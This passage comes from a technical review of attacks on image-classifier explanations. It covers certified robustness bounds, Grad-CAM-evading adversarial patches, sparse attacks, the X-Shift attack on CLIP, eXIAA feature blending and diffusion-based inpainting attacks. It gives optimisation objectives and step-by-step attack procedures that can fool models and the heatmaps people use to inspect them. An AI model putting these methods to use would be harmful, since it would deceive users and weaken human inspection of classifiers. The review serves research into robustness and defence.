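The 0.5 is only an example. If the patch and the photograph behind it both had random values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the distance would be about 45. The largest possible distance is about 111.

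For comparison, consider an $l_\infty$ ball with the common radius of 8/255. Its farthest corner is a picture in which all 150,528 values change by the full 8/255:

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

The patch is more than four times as far from the original picture as any picture in this ball. A much smaller patch, of 14 by 14 pixels, is also outside the ball. Its $l_2$ distance is 12.1, slightly less than that of the corner, but it changes each value it covers by 16 times the permitted amount.

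Anani and colleagues certify an $l_2$ radius of 0.10 by default and 0.22 at most. The patch lies at about 550 times the default radius and about 250 times the largest. To stay within 0.10, it could change each value by only 0.0009, a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The certificate also does not cover many of the faint attacks that earlier defences were built for, because the corner of the $l_\infty$ ball lies at about 120 times the default radius.

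A larger radius would not solve the problem. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports that the radius in randomized smoothing is at most about four times the noise level, even when all the noisy copies agree. A radius of 55.4 would therefore need noise with a standard deviation of about 14, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The ball would also contain every picture whose pixel values differ from the original by at most 0.14 on average (as a root mean square), including pictures that ought to have different explanations. For a low-contrast photograph of a dog, one of these is a plain grey rectangle. If the heatmap stays the same when the dog is gone, it doesn't explain much about the dog. A useful guarantee against patches needs to be defined over patch-shaped changes.

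A deployed system receives only the altered picture, so it centres the certified ball on that picture rather than the original. Ghiasi and colleagues used smooth changes with a large norm to make certified classifiers return wrong labels with certificates that were still technically correct. As Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Likewise, every pixel of a patched picture's heatmap could be certified even though the heatmap highlights the wrong region.

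### When a Lipschitz bound excludes nothing

Lipschitz bounds seem to escape this problem because they have no fixed edge. If a map changes by at most $K$ times the distance around every picture, even if only within a small radius, then the same limit holds at any distance. Noppel and Wressnegger prove this by splitting a long line between two pictures into short steps and adding up the limits. A bound of this kind therefore does cover the patch. (The proof fails if the condition holds around only one picture, or only between pictures of the same class, because the line may pass through another class.)

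But a heatmap can only change so much. Suppose two heatmaps $h$ and $h'$ have no negative scores and each sums to one. Then

$$\|h-h'\|_1 \le \|h\|_1+\|h'\|_1 = 2$$

and the difference is exactly 2 when the maps have no highlighted pixel in common. Once $K$ times the distance reaches 2, the bound excludes nothing, since it allows the heat to move somewhere else entirely. With $K = 5$ this happens at a distance of 0.4. At the patch's distance of 55.4, it happens for any $K$ above 0.036.

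SmoothGrad is a real example. With noise of 0.5, its Lipschitz constant is at most 8 everywhere, which only guarantees that the patch moves the map by no more than 443 in $l_2$. But for a class probability, the averaged gradient can't be longer than about 1.6, so no two of these maps can differ by more than about 3.2. The Lipschitz bound therefore adds no information once two inputs are about 0.4 apart.

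A designer cannot make $K$ arbitrarily small, because an accurate heatmap should move when the object moves. Suppose a dog occupies 64 by 64 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 in every value. Moving it to another part of the picture erases it in one place and draws it in another, which is a change of 78.4. If all the heat is on the dog and moves with it, the map changes by 2, so $K$ must be at least 2/78.4, or 0.0255. Even with this smallest $K$, the bound for a patch of the same size and contrast is 0.0255 × 55.4, or 1.41. That allows about 71% of the heat to move and guarantees only that the other 29% stays in place. The 29% is the same for a dog of any size, as long as the patch matches it. With a fainter dog, $K$ has to be larger, and the bound soon allows all the heat to move.

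Tightening the Lipschitz bound requires further assumptions, for instance about curvature. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) constructs a model and an explanation method for which the explanation map moves by exactly the amount the bound allows.

In practice, the Lipschitz constant is also usually too large to give a useful radius. Brau and colleagues describe this problem for class scores. If the highest score leads the next by a margin $M$ and the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, the label cannot change within an $l_2$ radius of $M/(L\sqrt{2})$. The easy way to bound $L$ is to multiply the constants of all the layers. With a margin of 2 and $L = 1$, the radius is 1.41. With the same margin and ten layers that might each double a change, the bound on $L$ is 1,024 and the radius is 0.0014, even if the network as a whole never amplifies a change that much. Standard attention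 layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

Explanation research has met the same difficulty. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) judged an earlier smoothing bound too loose to be meaningful for attribution maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list explicit Lipschitz constants for attributions as an open problem. A different distance measure may help. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) studies another kind of attribution, which traces a prediction to training examples instead of pixels. Under Euclidean distance, its bounds were also uninformative. A distance adapted to the network's features reduced worst-case sensitivity 76-fold, and the method then certified 68.7% of the ranking pairs on CIFAR-10.

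### Changes of the same size can look different

Norms don't depend on where the changed values are, so shuffling the pixels of a change leaves all its norms the same. A photograph with 12,288 altered values scattered over it is exactly as far from the original as one with the same changes gathered into a solid patch, although the scattered changes look like static and the patch can show a recognizable object.

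Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured some of what a single norm leaves out. One of their measures of sparsity, the Hoyer measure, compares two norms of a change with $N$ values:

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}-\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

The measure is 0 if all values change equally and 1 if only one value changes. The table applies it to five changes to a 224 by 224 photograph, assuming that every value stays between 0 and 1.

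| Change | Largest change | l_1 | l_2 | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of plus or minus 8/255 on every value | 0.03 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0 |
| Every value brighter by 0.15 | 0.15 | 22,579 | 58.2 | 0 |
| 40 scattered values changed by 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 64 by 64 patch changed by 0.5 | 0.5 | 6,144 | 55.4 | 0.72 |
| 12,288 scattered values changed by 0.5 | 0.5 | 6,144 | 55.4 | 0.72 |

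Brightening the whole picture moves it farther from the original than the patch does, but viewers would probably attribute the change to exposure. The Hoyer measure cannot distinguish brightening from noise, or the patch from the scattered values. To do that, Duhme and colleagues use smoothness measures, which compare the change with a blurred copy of itself. Blurring removes most of the noise but leaves the brightening intact. If all the patch's values shift in the same direction, blurring alters only its edges.

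They then attacked image classifiers under norms with $p$ from 1 to 2, adjusting each attack's strength so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth changes, so the usual choices of 1 and 2 each favour one kind of change over the other.

Even a bound on a single norm leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the $l_1$ budget fixed (at 20 for ImageNet) and added a cap on how much any one value could change. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 or less. The median peak change fell by 80%, and the attacks spread the change over almost three times as many values. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's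 success rate only from 89% to 85%. Results varied more for the adversarially trained models.

These attacks evidently did not depend on concentrating the change in a few values. A patch's advantage is instead its larger $l_1$ norm, which in the table is about 300 times this budget. Both studies attacked labels rather than heatmaps, which may respond differently to the shape of a change.

### The predicted class has to stay the same

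Many definitions of explanation robustness cover only altered images that keep the same predicted class, because the heatmap should change when the label does. If a patch changes the label, these definitions don't restrict the heatmap, however small the alteration is. A classifier whose label flips at the slightest change would satisfy them easily, because hardly any altered images would be left to check.

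Anani and colleagues likewise describe the attack they defend against as one that changes the explanation but not the prediction. Their theorem does not assume that the prediction stays the same. It limits changes to the marks on the pixels but not to the label, so a user who needs both to stay fixed also needs a certificate for the label. Neither can change within the smaller of the two certificates' radii.

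Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that even an unchanged label is too weak a condition for comparing heatmaps. The model can give two pictures the same label but very different raw scores for that class, in which case a difference between their heatmaps can be justified. They propose comparing heatmaps only when these scores are close. To find such pictures, they train a small image generator for each original picture, which takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and about three minutes for a 224 by 224 pixel chest X-ray. The generated pictures look like the original but aren't always close to it in $l_2$. The resulting measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks, while the ranking from an older measure changed.

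The experiments apply the idea loosely, allowing the score to differ by as much as 5. The training formula penalizes only pictures whose score has dropped by less than 5, which pushes scores apart instead of keeping them close. The measure is also an average, so a rare but effective attack would barely affect it.

Removing the same-class condition would cover dual attacks, but a stable heatmap would still help an explanation-preserving attacker, such as the one who altered the stop sign. Noppel and Wressnegger consider requiring the heatmap to change noticeably whenever the label changes, which would expose the stop-sign attack but help a dual attacker who doesn't care how the heatmap changes.

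The remedy also conflicts with a Lipschitz condition. Two images on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. If their maps must differ by at least 0.5 and the Lipschitz constant $K$ is 5, no pair less than 0.1 apart can meet both requirements. A designer therefore has to decide which attacker matters more. A certificate with a small radius doesn't establish whether a patch at a distance of 55 will change the heatmap.

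### The case for norm balls

Despite these gaps, researchers keep using norm balls, partly because they are precise. Anyone can compute whether a picture lies inside the ball, whereas deciding whether it "would not arouse suspicion" needs a human judge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. It also argues that attacks must stay within the defence's stated limits. If the claim is that a defence resists $l_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an attack outside that limit is useful research but does not break the defence. By this rule, a patch that exceeds the certified limit and moves the heatmap does not invalidate the certificate, but it shows that the certificate may be of limited use.

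Norm balls are also easy to search, because an attack that steps outside the ball can return to the nearest point inside and continue. When Shirian and colleagues trimmed finished attacks to fit the norm cap instead of enforcing it during the search, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower, which would have made the models look far more robust than they were. For a limit such as "looks realistic", there is no exact way to find the nearest permitted picture.

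The benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) makes defences comparable by using a shared set of permitted changes. It measures the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every one of these changes. Attacks can give only an upper limit on this share, because a better attack might find more failures, while certificates give a lower limit.

Certificates can also rule out failures that testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

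Attackers who try to get harmful answers from a language model may write anything. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that without a norm bound, researchers struggle to define success, search for the worst case or compare defences. But it also notes that even robustness to small norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Gilmer and colleagues accept norm balls for research with other aims, such as better generalization, but for security research they ask for at least one realistic situation in which the attacker would face those limits.

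*RobustBench* calls robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, as do Rando and colleagues. Strictly, it is necessary only if the real attacker can make those small changes. Someone who can only stick a patch on an object cannot add faint noise to the whole picture, so a model could fail against the noise and still withstand the patch. Carlini and colleagues more cautiously write that a model without norm-bounded robustness will "almost certainly" lack robustness to more realistic attacks. That is a prediction about how networks behave, and only experiments with such attacks can test it.

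## Patches, sparse changes and pasted features

An ordinary adversarial patch makes the classifier return the attacker's label, but it is easy to find because the heatmap for that label usually lights up on the patch. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, built patches for a dual attack, which changes the label and keeps the patch dark on the Grad-CAM heatmap.

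Subramanya and colleagues change only the pixels inside one square, so their setup also tests the heatmap. If the label turns from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", the cause must lie in that square, and a faithful heatmap for "soccer ball" should mark it. Ghorbani's attack can change every pixel slightly, so the altered picture may contain stronger evidence for the label in a new place, and the new heatmap may be correct.

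### How a patch can stay dark

Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, $z$ the contents of the patch, and $\tilde x$ the picture with the patch pasted in. The attacker wants class $t$ and solves

$$\min_z\; \ell_{ce}(\tilde x;\,t)+\lambda\sum_{ij} m_{ij}\,\hat G^t_{ij}(\tilde x)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class $t$. In the second term, $\hat G^t$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for class $t$, scaled so that its values add up to one. The sum is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the patch. The formula does not limit what the patch looks like.

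The search starts from random pixels and takes 750 small steps, clipping the values to the valid range after each. For most of the ImageNet tests, $\lambda$ is 0.05. The heat share cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.05 when the target class has a probability of 95%, so the label term is larger than the penalty until the patch comes close to that probability.

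Unlike Ghorbani's attack, this search does not need softplus. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, and the activations respond to the patch even where the gradients do not.

To measure success, Subramanya and colleagues define the energy ratio:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{ij} m_{ij}\,G^t_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} G^t_{ij}}$$

The energy ratio is 1 if all the heat is on the patch and 0 if none is. The patch measures 64 by 64 pixels and covers about 8.2% of the picture, so a uniform heatmap has an energy ratio of about 8.2%. On a network whose last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, the patch covers exactly four of the 49 cells, and the attacker only has to keep the heat low in those four.

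### What the patches achieved

The main experiment used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a VGG19 network with batch normalization (VGG19-BN). The patch was in the top-left corner, away from most objects, and the target was a random wrong class. The test on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 used 5,000 images, with the patch in the top-right corner.

The last network in the table, GAIN, is a VGG19 trained on object outlines so that its Grad-CAM maps would highlight the right places. It classifies the 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC dataset. For this network, the attacker targeted the class to which it gave the lowest probability.

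| Network | Patch | Reached the target class (%) | Energy ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | ordinary | 99.98 | 76.26 |
| | hidden | 77.88 | 6.80 |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| | hidden | 90.3 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | ordinary | 99.9 | 71.3 |
| | hidden | 93.6 | 5.3 |
| GAIN | ordinary | 94.34 | 37.90 |
| | hidden | 94.70 | 3.2 |

On VGG19-BN, hiding the patch lowered the attack's success rate by about 22 percentage points. Only 2.95% of the images kept their original label, so in most of the failures the network predicted a class that was neither the original nor the target. The average energy ratio may include these failures, but they cannot account for its drop. Even if the patch had received no heat in any of them, the ratio would average 8.7% over the successful attacks, which is roughly the patch's share of the image area.

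Hiding the patch from the heatmap did not make the attack on GAIN less successful, so training on object outlines did not protect the heatmaps. The same was true of VGG19-BN when the attacker accepted any wrong label. In that attack, hiding the patch lowered the energy ratio from 50.87% to 2.61%, and the model kept the original label for about one picture in 2,000 with either patch.

A patch with almost no heat might itself look suspicious, so Subramanya and colleagues tried a variant that leaves the patch in the top-left corner and rewards heat in the top-right corner, instead of penalizing heat on the patch. It reached the target class in 83.5% of cases. The top-right corner's share of the heat rose from 1.65% to 7.57%, and the patch's share fell from 76.96% to 14.99%, still almost twice what it would be in an even heatmap. This version therefore hides the patch less completely but produces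 a more natural heatmap.

Each of these patches was made for a single picture. A universal patch is more practical because the attacker makes it once and can then paste it on pictures that weren't used to make it. Subramanya and colleagues made one for each of the 20 classes on GAIN. Averaged over the classes, the hidden patches reached the target in 93.6% of test pictures, compared with 98.8% for ordinary ones, and their energy ratio was 0.9% instead of 69.6%. The patch for "cow" was the weakest and worked only 34.3% of the time.

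The energy ratios of the ordinary patches varied much more. The ratio was 98.2% for the "TV" patch, but 1.1% for "potted plant" and 0.0% for "bus". Grad-CAM can evidently miss a patch even when the attacker hasn't optimized it to hide from the explanation.

The last test used a different explanation method, the occlusion map, which is made by sliding a small black box over the picture and recording how far the class score drops at each position. On GAIN, ordinary patches contained 80.44% of the heat in these maps, and patches optimized against Grad-CAM contained 31.59%. Subramanya and colleagues describe the optimized patches as hidden here too, but 31.59% is almost four times the patch's share of the area, and a person looking at the map would probably still notice the corner.

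### Whether a hidden patch proves the heatmap wrong

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. One possible reply is that adding the patch changed the label, but the heatmap describes only the patched image, in which the network may rely on something else.

Suppose the score for "soccer ball" is $p\cdot r$, where $p$ measures a pattern in the patch and $r$ measures the grass. Adding the patch changes $p$ from 0 to 1, which raises the score from 0 to $r$. Removing either the patch or the grass would return the score to 0, so both deserve some heat, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each of them $r/2$. With more regions in the product, the patch's share would be smaller. This reply can therefore justify a heatmap that spreads the heat, but it does little to justify one that puts almost none on the patch.

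A better reply is that Grad-CAM explains the score of one class, while the class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, as Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) point out in *DiffGradCAM*. Suppose a picture scores 12 for "bulldog" and 5 for "soccer ball", and the patch changes these to 4 and 6. The label flips mostly because the "bulldog" score fell. A heatmap for "soccer ball" explains the 6 and need not show that fall. Subramanya and colleagues report no class scores, so their results do not rule this out.

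Piland and colleagues instead propose explaining the class's score minus a summary of the other scores, and they recommend the mean for networks with many classes. The mean would hardly help in the bulldog example, since with 1,000 classes the bulldog's score would be only one of the 999 averaged. Subtracting the highest rival score, another of their options, would show more of the collapse if "bulldog" is still the runner-up. They tested these maps on models retrained to produce misleading heatmaps, which is a different threat from a patch.

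Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, so it cannot show that a feature counts for the class on the left of the picture and against it on the right. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that the method can therefore highlight places that the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient and activation at each position before adding up the maps.

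This flaw cannot explain the hidden patches on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, if the heatmaps come from the last convolutional layer. Both networks end by averaging each activation map over its $Z$ positions and passing the averages through one linear layer:

$$y^c=b^c+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{ij}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient is then $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging it changes nothing, and Draelos and Carin prove that the two methods give the same map. The formula also shows that, for these networks, Grad-CAM's value at each grid position before the ReLU is exactly what that position adds to the class score.

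According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Grad-CAM treats each grid cell as if it described the pixels beneath it, although the part of the picture that can influence that cell (its receptive field) is usually very large. A local change also spreads through a network. In the label-attack experiments in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) changed 0.21% of the input values on average, and 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer changed as a result. A patch in the corner can thus put evidence for "soccer ball" into cells near the middle, and Grad-CAM then colours the pixels under those cells.

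Heatmaps can also be misleading without a patch. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of its input. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family still gave that part positive scores. If a heatmap can mark pixels the model cannot use, it is less surprising that it can also omit pixels the prediction depends on.

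Although the occlusion test was run as a transfer experiment, it also bears directly on this question, because it measures how the score changes when pixels are changed. It gave the hidden patches on GAIN about 32% of the heat, ten times as much as Grad-CAM did, so the network's score still depended heavily on the patch. Occlusion may understate this dependence, because a small box covers only part of the patch and the rest may be enough to keep the score up. Putting the original pixels back into the square also restores the original label, by construction.

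People usually read a heatmap laid over a photograph as a map of the pixels that mattered, and a Grad-CAM map that omits the patch is wrong in that sense. It may still be correct as a map of the network's last layer, but few readers would think to interpret it that way.

The argument works only because the attacker could not change anything outside the square. Subramanya and colleagues also let the attack alter the whole picture, by at most 8/255. They then drew boxes around the hot regions of the heatmap for the original class and compared them with the real objects. The boxes were wrong for 66.68% of clean pictures, 67.74% after a standard attack on the label and 76.02% after their own attack. They note that such results do not necessarily show that the heatmap is wrong. The same caution applies to attacks that scatter changes over the picture.

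### Changing only a few pixels

A sparse attack changes a small number of pixels, which can be anywhere in the image rather than grouped together as in a patch. *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that searches for the smallest set of values to change in order to alter the explanation but not the prediction. On images and tabular data, it changed fewer values than a standard gradient attack with an $l_0$ limit and altered the explanations more.

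They could also hide the $k$ most important features of an explanation by changing fewer than $k$ values. An obvious way to hide $k$ pixels from integrated gradients with a black baseline is to paint all $k$ black. With fewer changes, some pixels lose their attribution even though their own values stay the same. Someone who looks for tampering only among the pixels that lost attribution could therefore miss the altered ones.

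X-Shift, the 2026 attack by Babadi and Karimipour, combines sparsity with a target for the heatmap. It works on CLIP, whose heatmaps score each square of a grid by its similarity to a phrase. The attacker picks a wrong phrase, such as "ground", and minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L_{\text{map}}+a\,L_{\text{label}}+b\,L_{\text{margin}}+c\,L_{\text{sharp}}$$

The first term raises the similarity between the wrong phrase and the squares that already match it best, and lowers it for the other squares. The second is a cross-entropy loss that preserves the original label. The third pushes the wrong phrase's similarity to each square above that of every other phrase by some margin, and the fourth is meant to sharpen the map. After every step, the attack undoes all but the $k$ largest changes to the picture.

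Two signs in the attack's published formulas are wrong. As printed, the fourth term would flatten the map, and the update step would increase the loss. Babadi and Karimipour also give no value for $k$, so the results do not show how sparse the changes were.

Every step of the attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which is computed by backpropagating through the network's weights. The attack therefore needs access to those weights, although the paper calls the setting "grey-box" and says that no access to the model's parameters or architecture is needed. This access is realistic for CLIP, whose weights are public, but not for a model that an attacker can only query.

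The table shows the IoU between the most similar squares before and after the attack for three versions of CLIP. A lower value means the heatmap moved more.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

When both sets are the same size, an IoU of 0.450 means about 62% of the top squares stayed in the top set, and an IoU of 0.867 means about 93% did. The effect is moderate on ImageNet and MS-COCO and weak on Flickr30k, although Babadi and Karimipour describe it as consistent across all three. They did not test random noise of the same size, so the Flickr30k results are hard to distinguish from ordinary instability.

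On the airplane and cat pictures, standard attacks on the label moved the heatmaps further than X-Shift did. Their IoUs were 0.15 to 0.20 for the airplane, against 0.23 for X-Shift, and 0.06 to 0.38 for the cat, against 0.50. But X-Shift left the label unchanged and could change each value by at most 4/255. The standard attacks changed the label each time and were allowed changes of up to 128/255.

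An attacker may not know which version of CLIP a system uses. In a separate test, changes made for ViT-B/32 also worked to some extent on the other two versions, with IoUs of 0.59 and 0.63. Changes made for ViT-L/14 had little effect on the other versions. On ViT-B/32, the IoU was 0.86 and the rank correlation was 0.99, so the order of the squares barely changed.

### Pasting in features from another picture

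The attacks described so far find their changes by following a gradient. The eXIAA attack, introduced in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025), instead takes its changes from another photograph. It has four steps.

1. Ask the classifier for its second choice. For a picture of a dog this might be "cat".
2. Among available pictures of cats, take the one that the classifier labels "cat" with the highest confidence.
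3. Get the explanation of that cat picture, and keep a chosen share of its features with the highest positive attributions. A feature here is one colour value of one pixel.
4. Blend those features into the dog picture at the same positions.

If $x$ is the original picture, $\bar x$ the cat picture and $\alpha$ the blend weight, each selected value becomes

$$\hat x_i=(1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha\,\bar x_i$$

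and all other values stay as they were. The attacker needs the classifier's predictions and explanations, but no weights and no repeated search. The explanations can reveal a good deal, though. A service that returns saliency maps, for instance, hands out the size of the gradient at every pixel, which is part of what a gradient attack would use.

The blended features come from a real photograph and follow the outline of a real object, so the attacker's limit is the source of the content. Yet the change can be tiny. From the formula,

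$$|\hat x_i-x_i|=\alpha\,|\bar x_i-x_i|\le\alpha$$

because two values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. With $\alpha=0.03$ no value changes by more than 0.03, which is less than 8/255, or about 0.031. The whole attack then lies inside the $l_\infty$ ball that norm-bounded defences commonly assume. A structured attack need not be a large one.

Even a small change can fall outside a certificate. Changing 1% of a photograph's values by 0.01 each gives an $l_2$ distance of 0.39, almost four times the default radius that Anani and colleagues certify. Blend weights above 8/255 may also push some values outside the usual $l_\infty$ ball. The largest weight in the tests was 0.15, or about 38/255.

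Pesce and colleagues ran the attack, eXIAA, on ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. They measured the sum of the absolute changes in the explanation as a percentage of the original explanation's total, and compared the attack with Gaussian noise. The table shows the results for $\alpha=0.03$, with eXIAA first and noise second in each cell. DeepLIFT SHAP is an attribution method that compares the picture with several baselines and averages the results.

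| Network | Explanation method | 1% of features | 10% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | saliency map | 24.9 / 22.2 | 48.9 / 40.1 | 62.2 / 55.2 |
| | integrated gradients | 14.0 / 17.5 | 40.7 / 38.7 | 71.6 / 57.8 |
| | DeepLIFT SHAP | 11.5 / 15.1 | 37.6 / 35.4 | 67.4 / 53.5 |
| ViT-B16 | saliency map | 22.3 / 8.8 | 49.8 / 23.6 | 68.1 / 42.5 |
| | integrated gradients | 12.3 / 4.2 | 37.9 / 13.1 | 69.5 / 28.5 |
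| | DeepLIFT SHAP | 25.9 / 11.0 | 71.9 / 31.5 | 120.5 / 59.0 |

On ViT-B16, the attack clearly changed explanations more than noise did, often two or three times as much. The results on ResNet-18 were much weaker. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, noise changed the explanation more than the attack did when the attack injected only 1% or 5% of the features. These small shares matter most to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Pesce and colleagues nevertheless write that their method significantly outperforms noise at equal blend weights.

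Where blending beat noise, part of its advantage may come from a larger change, because the blended pictures differed slightly more from the originals by structural similarity. At $\alpha=0.03$ the classifier's confidence in the original class moved by less than 2.5 percentage points on average, but at $\alpha=0.15$ and a share of 80% it moved by almost 17 points on ResNet-18 with DeepLIFT SHAP. An average change in confidence does not show how many labels flipped.

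Using features from the runner-up class seems to help. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, these features changed the explanations at least as much as features from any other class. High-confidence pictures also worked better than those ranked 95th to 100th in their class.

eXIAA was not the first attack of this kind to do without the model's internals, although Pesce and colleagues write that earlier methods all needed access to the weights or several steps. AttaXAI, from *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), already used neither gradients nor other internals, and it could push an explanation towards any target that the attacker chose. Its tests covered four models and five explanation methods. eXIAA has no such target. It disturbs the explanation in a single step, and the attacker takes whatever map comes out.

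### From older networks to transformers

The hidden-patch experiments used convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016. X-Shift and eXIAA both affected transformers, and eXIAA's advantage over noise was larger on ViT-B16 than on ResNet-18. But both attacks scatter their changes across the image, so neither repeats the controlled hidden-patch test.

In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) optimize a patch of 84 by 84 pixels to produce the label "toaster" while being hard for people to see. The attack has no term for the heatmap. Across four networks, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in about 70% of the attacked pictures (53.7% on ResNet-50 and 81.3% on Swin-Base, a transformer).

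These figures are weaker evidence of concealment than they appear, because the patch covers only 14% of the picture and a random point would fall outside it 86% of the time. The hottest point lay inside the patch more than three times as often as chance on ResNet-50 (46.3%), but only slightly more often than chance on Swin-Base (18.7%). Chance is also a rough baseline, because the attack uses Grad-CAM to place the patch where the heatmap for the original class is strong. The hottest point of the clean picture might often lie there too, but Dutta and Zhang do not report how often it does.

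One reason to expect that patches can hide on transformers is that attention lets distant parts of a picture exchange information, in many designs from the first layer on, so evidence from a corner can reach the middle. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says it is unclear whether positions in a transformer's feature map correspond to the pixels beneath them. If they do not, even the heatmap of a clean picture is hard to interpret, and a patch that looks dark in the heatmap would be weaker evidence of a successful attack.

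Subramanya and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network and pasted the patch digitally, at a position fixed in advance. Their 6.80% therefore applies to an attacker who knows the network and can edit the image file. To extend the result to current models, someone would have to restore the heatmap penalty to the objective, run the attack on a vision transformer, and report the energy ratio alongside that of an ordinary patch in the same place.

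## Inpainting and what the right explanation is afterwards

A patch can contain any pixels, so it usually looks out of place. Inpainting fills a masked region with content that fits its surroundings. It can replace a man in a photograph with a plausible hillside, which makes the edit hard to notice. Inpainting also makes the explanation hard to judge. When Subramanya and colleagues pasted a patch into a corner, they knew that the patch had caused the new label, so a heatmap that left the corner dark had missed the cause. But if an edit removes an object that the original explanation mentioned, a good explanation has to change.

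### How diffusion inpainting works

Many inpainting tools use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Training starts with a clean picture $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, until only noise is left. The picture at step $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The network sees $x_t$ and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step.

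Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, turned such a model into an inpainting tool without retraining it. Their method works as follows:

1. Mark the region to replace with a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside.
2. Fill the whole canvas with random noise.
3. Let the network remove one step's worth of noise from the whole canvas. Call the result $\tilde x_{t-1}$.
4. Take the original picture, add noise to it up to the level of step $t-1$, and paste it over everything outside the mask:

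$$x_{t-1}=m\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no noise is left.

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the final image, the surroundings are restored to the original pixels, and the region contains content that the network generated with those surroundings as input.

With these steps alone, the new content matched the texture around it but often made no sense. In one example, the missing part of a dog was filled with fur. The method pastes in the surroundings without regard to what the network has just drawn, so the two never fully match. Lugmayr and colleagues therefore add some noise back to the combined picture and denoise it again, several times, before moving on. The benefit levels off after about ten repetitions.

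An inpainting attacker who leaves the surroundings untouched can't do anything that a patch attacker with the same region couldn't, so a guarantee against every possible patch in that region would also cover such inpainting. But the region may be as large as a person. Some tools also change the rest of the picture slightly, because they work on a compressed version of it. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) had to fine-tune the part of their model that decompresses the picture to keep the background close to the original.

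### What an attacker can choose

An attacker can choose the region, and so which object disappears. They can also choose what replaces it, for example with a text prompt or a reference picture. They can also influence the sampling path, which is the sequence of half-finished pictures that leads from noise to the result. The simplest way is to generate fifty fillings from different random noise and keep the one that misleads the model most, which requires no knowledge of the model's weights.

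Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, steer the path directly. Their attack, ScoreAdv, aims to produce a picture that shows class $y$ to people but that a classifier assigns to another class, $y_{tar}$. At each step, the diffusion model removes noise as it would for an ordinary picture of class $y$, which gives an unfinished picture $u$. The attack then nudges $u$ in the direction that makes the classifier favour the wrong class:

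$$u'=u+s\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_u\log p(y_{tar}\mid u)$$

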